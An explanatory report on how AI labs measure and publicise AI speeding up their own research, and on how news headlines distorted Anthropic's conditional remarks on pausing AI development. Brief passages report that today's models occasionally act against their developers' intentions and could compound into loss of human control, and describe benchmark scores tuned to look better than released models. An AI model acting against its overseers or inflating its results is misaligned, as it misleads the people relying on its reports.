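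Fortune opened its story by saying that OpenAI's agents produce "more than three days of research output" for each day the company's researchers work, but the underlying figure measures how long the agents run. Jungco pointed out in eWeek that OpenAI hadn't shown that 3.1 times the running time yields 3.1 times the science. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, so it's unclear from the record how much the agents contributed.

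OpenAI has since made the figure easier to misread. In a post about business customers, it repeated the 3.1 as evidence of value, under the heading "More work becomes worth doing". In its November post, it listed lines of code and experiments under "Outputs", next to its index of model capability. Code and experiments are in a sense outputs of the research staff, but only the index measures how good the models are.

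### Tasks finished, and tasks "failed"

The 46% in OpenAI's November post, up from 23% in March, is a better kind of figure because it counts tasks that agents finished, not just hours they spent. Researchers had chosen to delegate these tasks, as the summary line of The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) makes clear. The article's headline refers to them as tasks that take researchers two to four hours, as if OpenAI had sampled them from all of its research.

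Researchers presumably don't give agents tasks they expect them to fail, so the success rate for all research tasks of that length would probably be lower than 46%. This selection can also hide improvement, because researchers assign harder tasks as they come to trust agents, and the success rate may stay the same while the agents get better.

Udinmwen (2026) covered the post for TechRadar. In its social media summary, TechRadar wrote that agents complete 46% of multi-hour jobs "yet fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". OpenAI had reported a 25% success rate for inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

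If agents complete 25% of inference-code tasks unaided, they don't necessarily fail the other 75%, because some of those may have succeeded after a person stepped in. Describing the same result as "fail 75%" therefore isn't quite equivalency framing. The group that succeeded with help could be large. In the tasks of four to eight hours that OpenAI described in September, people had intervened in over half of the successes. If the same were true of the inference-code tasks, agents would have finished at least 50% of them, with or without help, and failed at most 50%. The September figure covered other work, so this is only an illustration of how far "fail 75%" could be from the truth.

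TechRadar also switched measures mid-sentence, giving the share of research tasks in general that were completed but the share of inference-code tasks that failed. Stated the same way, the rates are 46% and 25%, which is still a wide gap.

Two fair descriptions of the same thing can leave readers with different impressions. Psychologists use the term "attribute framing" for describing a single property of something in positive or negative terms. In 1988 Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth tested its effect with minced beef, using the same split as TechRadar. People rated the beef more favourably when it was labelled 75% lean than when it was labelled 25% fat. The difference was smaller among people who tasted it. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI can watch its agents write inference code, so readers of these reports can't check the wording against direct experience.

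Framing can have a large effect even when the stakes are high. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, doctors and business students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read how many patients out of 100 survive each treatment, and others read how many die. Radiation was the choice of 18% of those who read the survival figures and 44% of those who read the mortality figures, which made the deaths during surgery stand out. The doctors were no less affected than the patients, so expertise may not protect specialists from the same effect when they read the labs' reports.

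### Tests of what a model can do

Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up measures a model's ability rather than how much people use it. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times the original speed.

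A reader who sees only the 52-fold figure may conclude that Anthropic now trains its models 52 times faster, a reading Anthropic warns against in a footnote. The multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic has presumably put far more work into its production code than into the code in the test. Because the test compares models with each other and with people on identical work, it is still good evidence that Claude improved very quickly at one well-defined part of research.

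A model's ability to choose the next step in research is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models for a better next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The 64% figure therefore doesn't show that the model has better judgement than a researcher, because Anthropic deliberately chose those cases for the researcher's mistakes.

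### Whether progress itself has sped up

To measure progress more broadly, labs combine many benchmarks into one score, called a capability index, and track how fast the best score rises. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its internal index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI was already writing most of Google's production code by then, although about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This is the clearest evidence against treating the share of code written by AI as a measure of how fast AI is progressing.

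A month later, Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, credited recursive self-improvement in an interview. A reader who saw only the interview would think that AI had already changed the pace at Google, the opposite of what the October report alone would suggest.

Both statements could be true. Improvements tend to get harder to find, so a lab may need increasing help to keep its index rising at the old rate. AI would then be a major factor in gains that are no faster than before. An index can show whether the pace has changed, but not what it would have been without AI. The two accounts are harder to reconcile on the company's one above-trend result, the score of its Gemini 4 Argon model, which in October it credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

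METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough attempt so far to measure how fast the company's models are improving and why. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR says it took no payment, although Salvaggio describes the report as commissioned by Anthropic, which suggests a paid job. METR did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

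The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed. METR estimated that the scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

METR was less certain than the interval suggests. Other ways of running the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR thought this might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR's conclusion of "around twice" is a judgement that also draws on evidence the public can't see.

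Some of that evidence concerns models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone with only the public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then returned to its old rate. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models' scores rule that out. An outsider who checked METR's estimate using only public models might therefore reach a different answer in good faith.

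The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the acceleration itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it, and thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger role in late 2025 than they did a year later. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI, along with METR's analysis of what might slow progress. The public therefore has less evidence that AI caused the speed-up than that the speed-up happened, although AI's role is what bears on self-improvement.

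AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI improving itself. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found it in three. The acceleration seemed to coincide with the release of "reasoning" models in 2024, which labs train to work through a problem before answering. A new training method could speed up progress in this way even if people did all of the research.

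Epoch AI also warned that the acceleration might be less general than it appears from the headline numbers. Models improve fastest at tasks like programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, because labs can train them on millions of checked attempts. Benchmarks consist largely of such tasks because a computer can score them. Salvaggio makes this objection to METR's report, arguing that better scores on checkable tasks don't show progress in the other abilities a self-improving system would need.

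Progress on tasks that are easy to check may not carry over to other work. This is a good objection to reading "twice as fast" as a statement about AI in general, and METR largely concedes it by limiting itself to well-specified tasks. The objection is less reassuring about risk, because much of the work of building a model, such as making training code run faster, is also easy to check. AI could therefore speed up a good deal of AI research without improving at anything else.

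Readers who have learned to discount activity figures may also discount too much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's estimate and works backwards to what it implies about the researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and on how efficiently the methods use that power. Researchers only improve the methods. If they alone are to double overall progress, the methods must improve more than twice as fast, and after allowing for uncertainty Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.
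2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need computing power too. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the result, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up in labour must keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months, it might need to be about 10 times.

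Cotra calls the result very uncertain. It matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress caused by AI, which Cotra thinks the company has already crossed. The result also depends heavily on how researchers' productivity is converted into progress. The formula Kwa used implies that researchers must be about 3.5 times as productive to double progress, while Cotra's reasoning puts the figure near 10. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra notes is surprisingly close, but they are again estimating their own speed.

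## What studies of press releases show about where exaggeration starts

Researchers who traced exaggerated claims in health news back to their sources found that the exaggeration was usually already in the press release, though people tend to blame the journalist. They could do this because anyone can compare a health press release with the published paper behind it, but an AI lab's account of its own research often has no such paper.

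### Exaggeration in health news

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) covers 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the papers behind them, and 668 news stories. The researchers counted a press release or story as exaggerating if it went further than the paper did. They didn't judge whether the paper was right, so they didn't count any exaggeration in the paper itself.

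The researchers coded three kinds of claim. They rated advice on four levels, from none to explicit advice aimed at the reader. They rated causal claims drawn from correlational research on a seven-point scale, where "linked to cancer risk" ranks below "might increase cancer risk", which ranks below "increases cancer risk". For research on animals or cells, they checked whether the text presented the findings as if they were about people, as when a study of stressed rodents becomes a story about pregnant women.

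Two later studies used nearly the same method. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues coded 534 press releases from journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *The Lancet* for *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016). Bratton, Adams and colleagues sampled 348 press releases, issued in 2014 and 2015 by the same 20 universities as the earlier study, for *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (2019).

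| Press releases | Kind of claim | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release didn't | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 | Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Universities, 2011 | Causal | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Universities, 2011 | Animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |
| Journals, 2011 | Advice | 23% | 46% | 25% | 2.4 |
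| Journals, 2011 | Causal | 21% | 80% | 26% | 11 |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Advice | 51% | 49% | 60% | 0.7 |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Causal | 27% | 82% | 16% | 24 |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Animals to people | 21% | 72% | 9% | 27 |

For causal claims in 2011, 81% of stories exaggerated when the press release did and 18% when it didn't, so exaggeration was 4.5 times as likely in the first group. The odds ratio is larger, at roughly 20, because it compares odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds were 81 to 19, or about 4.3, when the press release exaggerated, and 18 to 82, or about 0.22, when it didn't. The odds ratio of 56 for animal research is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 211.

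These percentages give a rough idea of how much exaggeration starts before the journalist writes the story. In the 2011 university sample, 92 stories followed press releases with exaggerated causal claims, and about 75 of those stories were exaggerated too. Of the 169 stories that followed more careful press releases, about 30 were exaggerated. So about 70% of the exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated press release, but some journalists would have exaggerated anyway. If all 261 stories had been exaggerated at the 18% rate found with careful press releases, the total would have fallen from about 105 to 47. Careful press releases could therefore have prevented a little over half of the exaggerated stories, but only if the wording of the press release explains the whole difference between the two groups.

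The result for causal claims is the most solid. It held up in all three samples, and *Causal interpretation of correlational studies* (Buhse, Rahn and colleagues, 2018) found a similar problem in medical news for German doctors, where 45% of headlines made a stronger causal claim than the paper. The seven-point scale overstates how much exaggeration there is, because readers don't consistently treat "might increase" as stronger than "linked to". When the Cardiff team behind the British studies stopped counting differences that readers don't notice, the share of 2011 university press releases that exaggerated fell from 33% to 19%, but the link between press releases and news remained strong.

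The result for advice failed to replicate, probably because the coding was flawed. For example, if a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and the press officer added a sensible warning not to eat too much, the coders had to count the warning as exaggeration because it wasn't in the paper.

Scientists share responsibility for exaggeration with press officers, since they usually help to draft university press releases and approve them before they go out. They tend to be less involved in journal press releases, which contained less exaggeration. Sumner and colleagues suggested that journals may be under less pressure than universities to compete for attention.

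### Whether exaggeration earns coverage

All three British studies found no evidence that exaggeration brought press releases more news coverage. In the 2011 university sample, for example, 57% of press releases with exaggerated causal claims made the news, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If exaggeration doesn't increase coverage, press offices could stop exaggerating without losing any.

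The three studies made eight such comparisons, however, and in seven of them exaggerated press releases received somewhat more coverage, though none of those differences was statistically significant. The eighth difference was significant and in the opposite direction. Journal press releases with exaggerated advice made the news 34% of the time, against 53% for the rest. The comparisons overlap, since coders often rated one press release for several kinds of claim, so they aren't eight independent tests. But the results fit a modest benefit from exaggeration about as well as no benefit. Bratton and colleagues also describe a Dutch study of 129 press releases in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news, with a confidence interval that only just excluded no difference.

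Exaggerated press releases may also describe duller research, which would hide any extra coverage that exaggeration brings. An experiment by Lewis Bott and colleagues avoided this problem by giving trainee journalists press releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and whether they included a caveat. Neither difference seemed to affect which stories the trainees chose. They said they chose mostly by the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience. If working journalists choose the same way, OpenAI and Anthropic have little need to exaggerate to get coverage, because self-improving AI is an appealing topic with a large audience.

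### Spin in the paper's abstract

Exaggeration can start even earlier than the press release. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) examined 70 medical trials and their press releases for "spin", meaning any reporting, deliberate or not, that emphasises the benefit of a treatment. A typical example is an abstract that dwells on a subgroup that did better and doesn't mention that the trial found no significant effect on its main outcome.

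Spin appeared in the conclusions of 40% of the abstracts. Press releases had spin 93% of the time when the abstract did, and 17% of the time when it didn't. Of the 41 trials that made the news, 21 had a news story with spin. In 19 of those cases the press release already had spin, and in 16 the spin went back to the abstract.

The spin also affected what people concluded. Some pairs of assessors read only the paper and others read only the press release, and both judged whether patients should get the treatment. Those who read the press release overrated the treatment in 48% of cases when the release had spin and 8% when it didn't.

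Scientists write their own abstracts, and other scientists review them before publication, so neither expertise nor peer review prevents this kind of spin. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020), Bratton, Adams and colleagues examined a later sample of 168 correlational studies and estimated that 40% of the published papers already made causal claims.

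### A trial that changed the press releases

These studies don't prove that exaggerated press releases cause exaggerated news. The press officer and the journalist might independently overstate a result because it is striking, or a scientist might make the same bold claim to both. Journalists do take quotes and facts from press releases, so some influence is very likely, but the studies can't measure how much.

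The best way to find out is to change press releases at random. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, did this with 312 press releases from nine British press offices, which sent in their drafts shortly before issuing them. The researchers randomly assigned each draft to one of four groups:

- In 64 drafts, they suggested matching the headline and main claim to the evidence, with words like "may" for correlational studies and direct causal language for experiments.
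- In 79, they suggested adding a statement about whether the study could show cause and effect.
- In 80, they suggested both.
- In the other 89, the control group, they suggested only an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage".

They then coded 2,257 news stories without knowing which group each one came from.

Press offices could reject the suggestions, and they accepted 41% of the changes to headlines and 60% of those to main claims. A bigger problem for the trial was that many drafts were already careful, so the two sets of press releases it compared ended up very similar. Among press releases about correlational studies, 76% had a cautious headline when the researchers had tried to match claims to evidence, and 70% did when they hadn't. For main claims, the figures were 91% and 82%.

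Adams and colleagues first compared the groups as randomised. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time where they had suggested matching claims and 52% of the time elsewhere, a statistically significant difference. For the stories' main claims, the figures were 62% and 60%, and the difference was not significant. The gaps were much larger when they ignored the randomisation and grouped press releases by whether their actual claims matched the evidence. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time if the press release's headline did and 32% if it didn't, and for main claims the figures were 67% and 39%. This second comparison is correlational, like the earlier studies.

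The two sets of results are compatible. If the 28-point gaps in the second comparison were entirely causal, the news should have differed by about 1.7 points in headlines and 2.5 in main claims, because the randomised groups themselves differed by only about 6 and 9 points. The actual differences in the news were 4 and 2 points. Differences this small are hard to distinguish from no effect, so the trial couldn't establish how strong the influence is. The significant result for headlines is also fragile, because it came from the group that received both suggestions, while the group that received only the suggestion about claims did slightly worse than the control group.

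News outlets covered 55% of press releases both with and without the suggestion to match claims to evidence. This is weak evidence that matching claims to evidence doesn't reduce coverage, because the two sets of press releases hardly differed.

Bratton and colleagues found that the share of press releases overstating a causal claim fell from 28% in the first half of 2014 to 13% in the first half of 2015, just after the first Cardiff study came out. They can't show that the study caused the drop, and exaggeration may have been unusually common in 2014. But press offices can evidently write short, appealing press releases without much exaggeration.

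### Lab posts with no paper behind them

Researchers using the Cardiff method would often find no exaggeration in a lab's post about its own research. The post is both the study and the press release, so there is no separate paper whose claims it could exaggerate.

Some posts are internally inconsistent. Anthropic's June post, for example, gave conflicting baselines for its eightfold rise in code, and Tom's Hardware repeated the one in the introduction. A post's introduction plays much the same role as a paper's abstract, so this resembles the pattern Yavchitz and colleagues found, though the inconsistency may have been a simple mistake.

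Researchers could also compare a post with a system card, a risk report or an outside assessment. They would have to look for understatement too, which the Cardiff team didn't count. Anthropic's public risk report, for example, left out the company's private estimate that AI had made its research almost twice as fast. A lab may have reasons to make its progress sound large to investors and small to regulators, whereas a university press office rarely gains by making a discovery sound minor.

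Evidence from medicine doesn't clearly show that the profit motive leads to more exaggeration, though it is an obvious reason to expect more from AI labs than from universities. Yavchitz and colleagues found spin in 45% of press releases about trials with commercial funding and 49% of the others. The sample was small, and the companies' trials had still gone through a journal's peer review. Universities also exaggerated often, despite having no shareholders to please. Companies may have a stronger motive, but the desire for attention seems to be enough to cause exaggeration.

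The more important difference is that outsiders can't see the data behind AI companies' claims. A health reporter who doubts a press release can read the paper or ask another scientist to, but a reporter who doubts that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research has no access to the records behind that figure.

Benchmarks are an exception because outsiders can often run the same test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that outside evaluations often produce substantially lower scores than developers report, partly because developers use non-standard prompts. It also says that the version of Llama 4 Maverick Meta submitted to a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were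 fudged a little bit".

When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it advertised the model's score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark that OpenAI had paid for. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know this. The score may have been accurate, but readers lacked a fact they needed to judge it.

These cases show that labs sometimes present results flatteringly, but not how often they do so. *GardenBench* (2026) describes selective publication of results as common among model providers but doesn't give a rate. By choosing which benchmarks to report, a lab could give too favourable an impression even if every score in its announcement is correct.

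No study seems to have traced claims from AI labs' posts to news stories the way the Cardiff team did for health. Research on AI news has mostly asked other questions. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American coverage emphasizes caution more and is more negative than coverage elsewhere, but a story's tone doesn't show whether it is faithful to its source. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) argues that AI hype starts partly with developers, who describe their systems in magical or superhuman terms, as when Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis compared the company's AlphaZero to a chess-playing alien. That claim is plausible and fits the findings from health research, but it rests on examples, not on a systematic comparison of sources and stories.

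### Summaries written by AI

Many readers now get research news from chatbot summaries, which can introduce exaggeration after the press release, without a journalist's involvement. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original scientific texts. They counted three ways of broadening a conclusion: dropping a quantity or a restriction to particular people (the most common), changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

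Some models drew such broad conclusions far more often than others. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained one. When Llama 3.3 70B summarised the abstracts under an instruction to avoid inaccuracies, 93 of the summaries contained one. The Claude models stayed closest to the originals and didn't differ significantly from them. For most models, the instruction to avoid inaccuracies made broad conclusions more likely, roughly doubling the odds, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with it.

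All ten models are now out of date, so these rates don't apply to current chatbots. The measure is also strict, because it counts changing "was associated" to "is associated" as broadening, which many readers would hardly notice. Dropping a restriction matters more, such as the fact that METR's estimate for Anthropic covered only well-specified tasks.

Readers take general claims to apply more widely than researchers intend. In *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees rated conclusions such as "statins reduce the risk" of heart problems. Laypeople thought these claims applied more widely, and found them more credible, than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. But in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*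 (2026), AI models that assessed papers on microbes and cancer mostly rated the strength of the evidence within one level of the experts' consensus.

A faithful summary can still mislead if the chatbot has read only the boldest part of the source. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had an OpenAI model rate how strongly the main result was stated in each section of about 14,000 papers. In six of the eight journals, the claims were weakest in the discussion section. A chatbot that can open only the abstract therefore tends to get a more confident version of the result. Something similar could happen to a chatbot that reads a lab's short post but not the 186-page risk report.

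Fabrication is also a problem in AI-written news. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports a manual check of 200 articles, half of which a detector had labelled as AI-generated. Of the articles labelled as AI-generated, 41% contained at least one made-up claim, such as a false quote or statistic, compared with 5% of those labelled as human-written.

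The publicity for Peters and Chin-Yee's own study went through the same stages as the health news. They compared AI summaries of full papers with summaries that experts wrote for doctors, and found an odds ratio of 4.85 for conclusions that were too broad. In the abstract, they described this as "nearly five times more likely", a common mistake with odds ratios. (If 20% of the experts' summaries had been too broad, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55% of the AI summaries were, which is less than three times as many.) Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* then announced that chatbots produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, although the study measured whether conclusions were broader than the original, not whether they were wrong. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*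 applied the fivefold figure to ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek across all 4,900 summaries, but the comparison with experts used only 600 summaries, none of them from Llama.

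## What headlines do to a careful text

Exaggeration in health news usually starts in the press release. Anthropic's 4 June 2026 post on self-improving AI, by contrast, was more careful than much of the coverage. Anthropic attached conditions to the idea of pausing AI development, and many news outlets left them out of their headlines.

### What Anthropic wrote about a pause

The passage comes in the post's last section, "What should we do?" Anthropic wrote that an effective slowdown, if one were possible, would "likely be a good thing", and that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" so that society and safety research could keep up. It also expected that if labs had a way to check on each other, it would slow down or pause, provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

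The rest of the passage is mostly about how hard this would be. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a lab that secretly carried on could take the lead. Countries have built such verification before, as for the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but it took decades, and Anthropic wrote, "We don't have that long." One lab could pause by itself immediately, but Anthropic thought this would mainly change who was ahead.

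Anthropic therefore favoured a slowdown in principle and wanted the means to carry one out, but it didn't propose that anyone stop in June. A spokesperson confirmed this, according to Business Insider's *Smart People Weigh in on Anthropic's AI Pause Proposal* (2026). The company wasn't calling for a pause, the spokesperson said, but wanted its leading competitors to have systems that would allow one. (Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did call for a slowdown in September.)

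### Six headlines

Six news stories illustrate the range of coverage. They were hand-picked, so they can't show how common each kind of headline was.

The Associated Press (AP) kept a condition in its headline. The full headline of its story, Chan and O'Brien's (2026) *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, ends with "if risks grow".

Three outlets dropped the conditions from their headlines. TheJournal.ie's *Anthropic calls for global 'pause' of AI development* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026) are versions of the same story from AFP, the French news agency. The headline of Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, continues "and urges a global pause on development".

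The remaining two headlines led with self-improvement and didn't mention a pause. They were Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* and Stokel-Walker's (2026) *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* in Scientific American.

Anthropic's conditions for a pause were that labs could verify it and that other developers took part, so even AP's condition wasn't Anthropic's. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause would have to specify a trigger, but it didn't name a level of risk that should be one. Other editors also supplied their own triggers. Scientific American's subheading describes labs preparing for a slowdown "if models begin building their own successors", and in The Irish Times' headline, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026), the trigger is society failing to manage the technology.

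The passage did not commit Anthropic to stopping while its rivals carried on, however great the danger. The substitution matters because someone who reads "if risks grow" will probably expect Anthropic to stop once the danger is great enough.

### Whether the stories restored the conditions

The table gives the paragraph in which each story first mentioned the main parts of Anthropic's position.

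| Story | Headline | Option to pause | Labs must act together | Labs must be able to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and O'Brien (AP) | Kept a condition | 2nd | 1st | 12th |
| TheJournal.ie (AFP) | Dropped the conditions | 3rd | 6th | 6th |
| The Straits Times (AFP) | Dropped the conditions | 3rd | 4th | 4th |
| Nolan (Fortune) | Dropped the conditions | Never | 4th | Never |
| Stokel-Walker (Scientific American) | Led with self-improvement | 3rd | 4th | 7th |
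| Axios | Led with self-improvement | Never | Never | Never |

The first six paragraphs of either AFP version gave Anthropic's whole position. But AFP's opening sentence contains a more serious error than the headlines do, because it presents a possible future as already beginning. AFP wrote that Anthropic suggested a pause because "the latest models are beginning to show signs they could escape human control". Anthropic reported no such signs. It wrote that today's models are occasionally misaligned, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions, and that in one possible future these failures could compound until people lost control.

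In Fortune, Nolan wrote in the fourth paragraph that Anthropic wanted a pause "but only if" several labs in several countries agreed to one. The condition is missing again further down, where Nolan noted that Anthropic had recently dropped a safety pledge "despite advocating for a pause on AI development", which makes the company look inconsistent. Anthropic had pledged not to train any AI system without a guarantee in advance that the safety measures were adequate. When it dropped the pledge in February, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors continued wouldn't help anyone. The June post makes much the same argument against pausing alone. A critic can fairly call that argument convenient, but Anthropic hadn't changed its mind about pausing alone between February and June.

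Axios never mentioned a pause, so its readers couldn't misunderstand the conditions for one. But its first sentence is less careful than its headline. Axios wrote in the headline that AI "could soon help build" its successors, then opened the article by saying that AI soon "will be able to advance itself without human involvement", an outcome Anthropic had called "not inevitable".

A CNN story outside these six did the least to correct its headline. ABC7, a Los Angeles station, ran it online as *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* (2026), and the headline continues "calls for global freeze on development". The article softens this to a suggestion that companies consider slowing or pausing. It quotes Jack Clark, who co-wrote the post, saying that the industry has a gas pedal but no brake pedal. It doesn't mention that Anthropic expected to pause only if others verifiably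 did.

### One story under several headlines

Editors usually write the headlines, so the same news agency story can run under headlines that differ in meaning. In Canada, an AP story appeared as Chan and O'Brien's (2026) *Anthropic urges a way to pause AI development as risks grow*, which preserves the idea of having the option to pause. In Turkey, Daily Sabah ran it as *Anthropic warns humans could lose control of AI, urges industry pause*, which replaces that option with a call for the pause itself.

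The headline on CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) is probably AFP's own, because the web address of the Straits Times version contains nearly the same words. Someone at the Straits Times seems to have changed "pause" to "freeze", which sounds less temporary. In New Zealand, Newstalk ZB's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) also has a stronger opening sentence, which says Anthropic is calling for a pause, while the other versions say it suggested one.

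Reuters seems to have made its own headline less accurate. On 5 June, ARY News in Pakistan ran a Reuters story as *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026), with "if risks rise" at the end of the headline. A day later Dawn, also in Pakistan, ran a longer Reuters story as *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns humans risk losing control* (2026). Reuters, not Dawn, probably changed the headline, because a forum post with the same headline as Dawn's links to a Reuters address that still contains the older one. The longer story itself is careful, reporting that Anthropic asked labs to "consider" a coordinated and verifiable pause and explaining the conditions.

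Editors may gain readers by choosing alarming words. Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) analysed experiments in which the website Upworthy showed different readers different headlines for the same story, covering about 105,000 headlines and more than 370 million views. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the share of people who clicked by about 2.3% in relative terms, so a headline that would have drawn 1,000 clicks would draw about 23 more. Upworthy was notorious for clickbait, and its readers may not resemble Reuters' readers. The health studies, by contrast, found little sign that exaggerated press releases got more news coverage, so journalists may not reward stronger wording even if readers do.

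A short headline can convey that a company is calling for the option to pause rather than for a pause itself. Singapore's Business Times did this in eleven words with *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026), since people know that having a pause button is different from pressing it. Explicit hedging doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. Gizmodo's *Anthropic (Sorta) Calls for Pause on AI Development* qualifies the call in its headline, but its first sentence says Anthropic urged a "unilateral" slowdown. The writer may have meant "universal", since Anthropic thought a unilateral pause would achieve little.

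### Anthropic's share of the responsibility

Health reporters who received a careful press release mostly wrote careful stories, so it is surprising that so many headlines about a careful post were misleading. This is only one case, chosen for its misleading headlines, so it can't show that AI news is less accurate than health news. But the form of the post may have contributed to the errors.

A busy editor can reuse a press release's headline, because it sums up the news. Anthropic's title was "When AI builds itself" and its subtitle was about progress toward recursive self-improvement. Axios and Scientific American built their headlines on that subject. The title, subtitle and introduction don't mention the pause, and the passage on it comes after several thousand words on code, experiments and possible futures. An editor who thought the pause was the real news had to summarise it themselves.

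The idea of an option is also easy to miss in the passage. In the last section, Anthropic used the word "pause" seven times but wrote of having "the option" only once. It opened the section by endorsing an effective slowdown and never wrote that it wasn't calling for a pause now. Saying so would have made the "freeze" headlines much harder to justify. Anthropic did say so to Business Insider, but only after many people had read those headlines.

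The headline writers still bear most of the responsibility. Both AFP versions quote the sentence about having the option, and Fortune's article includes the words "but only if", so the editors who dropped the conditions had a more accurate version in front of them. Anthropic also had a reason to put the passage last, because the argument for being able to pause depends on the evidence that AI research is speeding up. That order suits people who read the whole post, but few news readers would read that far.

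### Whether Anthropic was deliberately vague

A week after the post, the campaign group ControlAI, which wants an international ban on developing superintelligent AI, disputed the headlines and blamed Anthropic for them. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* argues that Anthropic's language was "deliberately vague", so that people worried about AI would hear concern while investors and technology enthusiasts heard that work would continue.

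ControlAI relies partly on what Anthropic's leaders have said elsewhere. When CNN's Anderson Cooper asked Clark whether the industry should slow or pause, Clark began by saying that Anthropic had built powerful technology and would keep building it. Two years earlier, Amodei had called pausing the "most extreme" version of an "extreme position". ControlAI saw the same method in a post that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki published a few days after Anthropic's. They wrote that an international organisation should make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed", and some readers took this as a call for a slowdown too.

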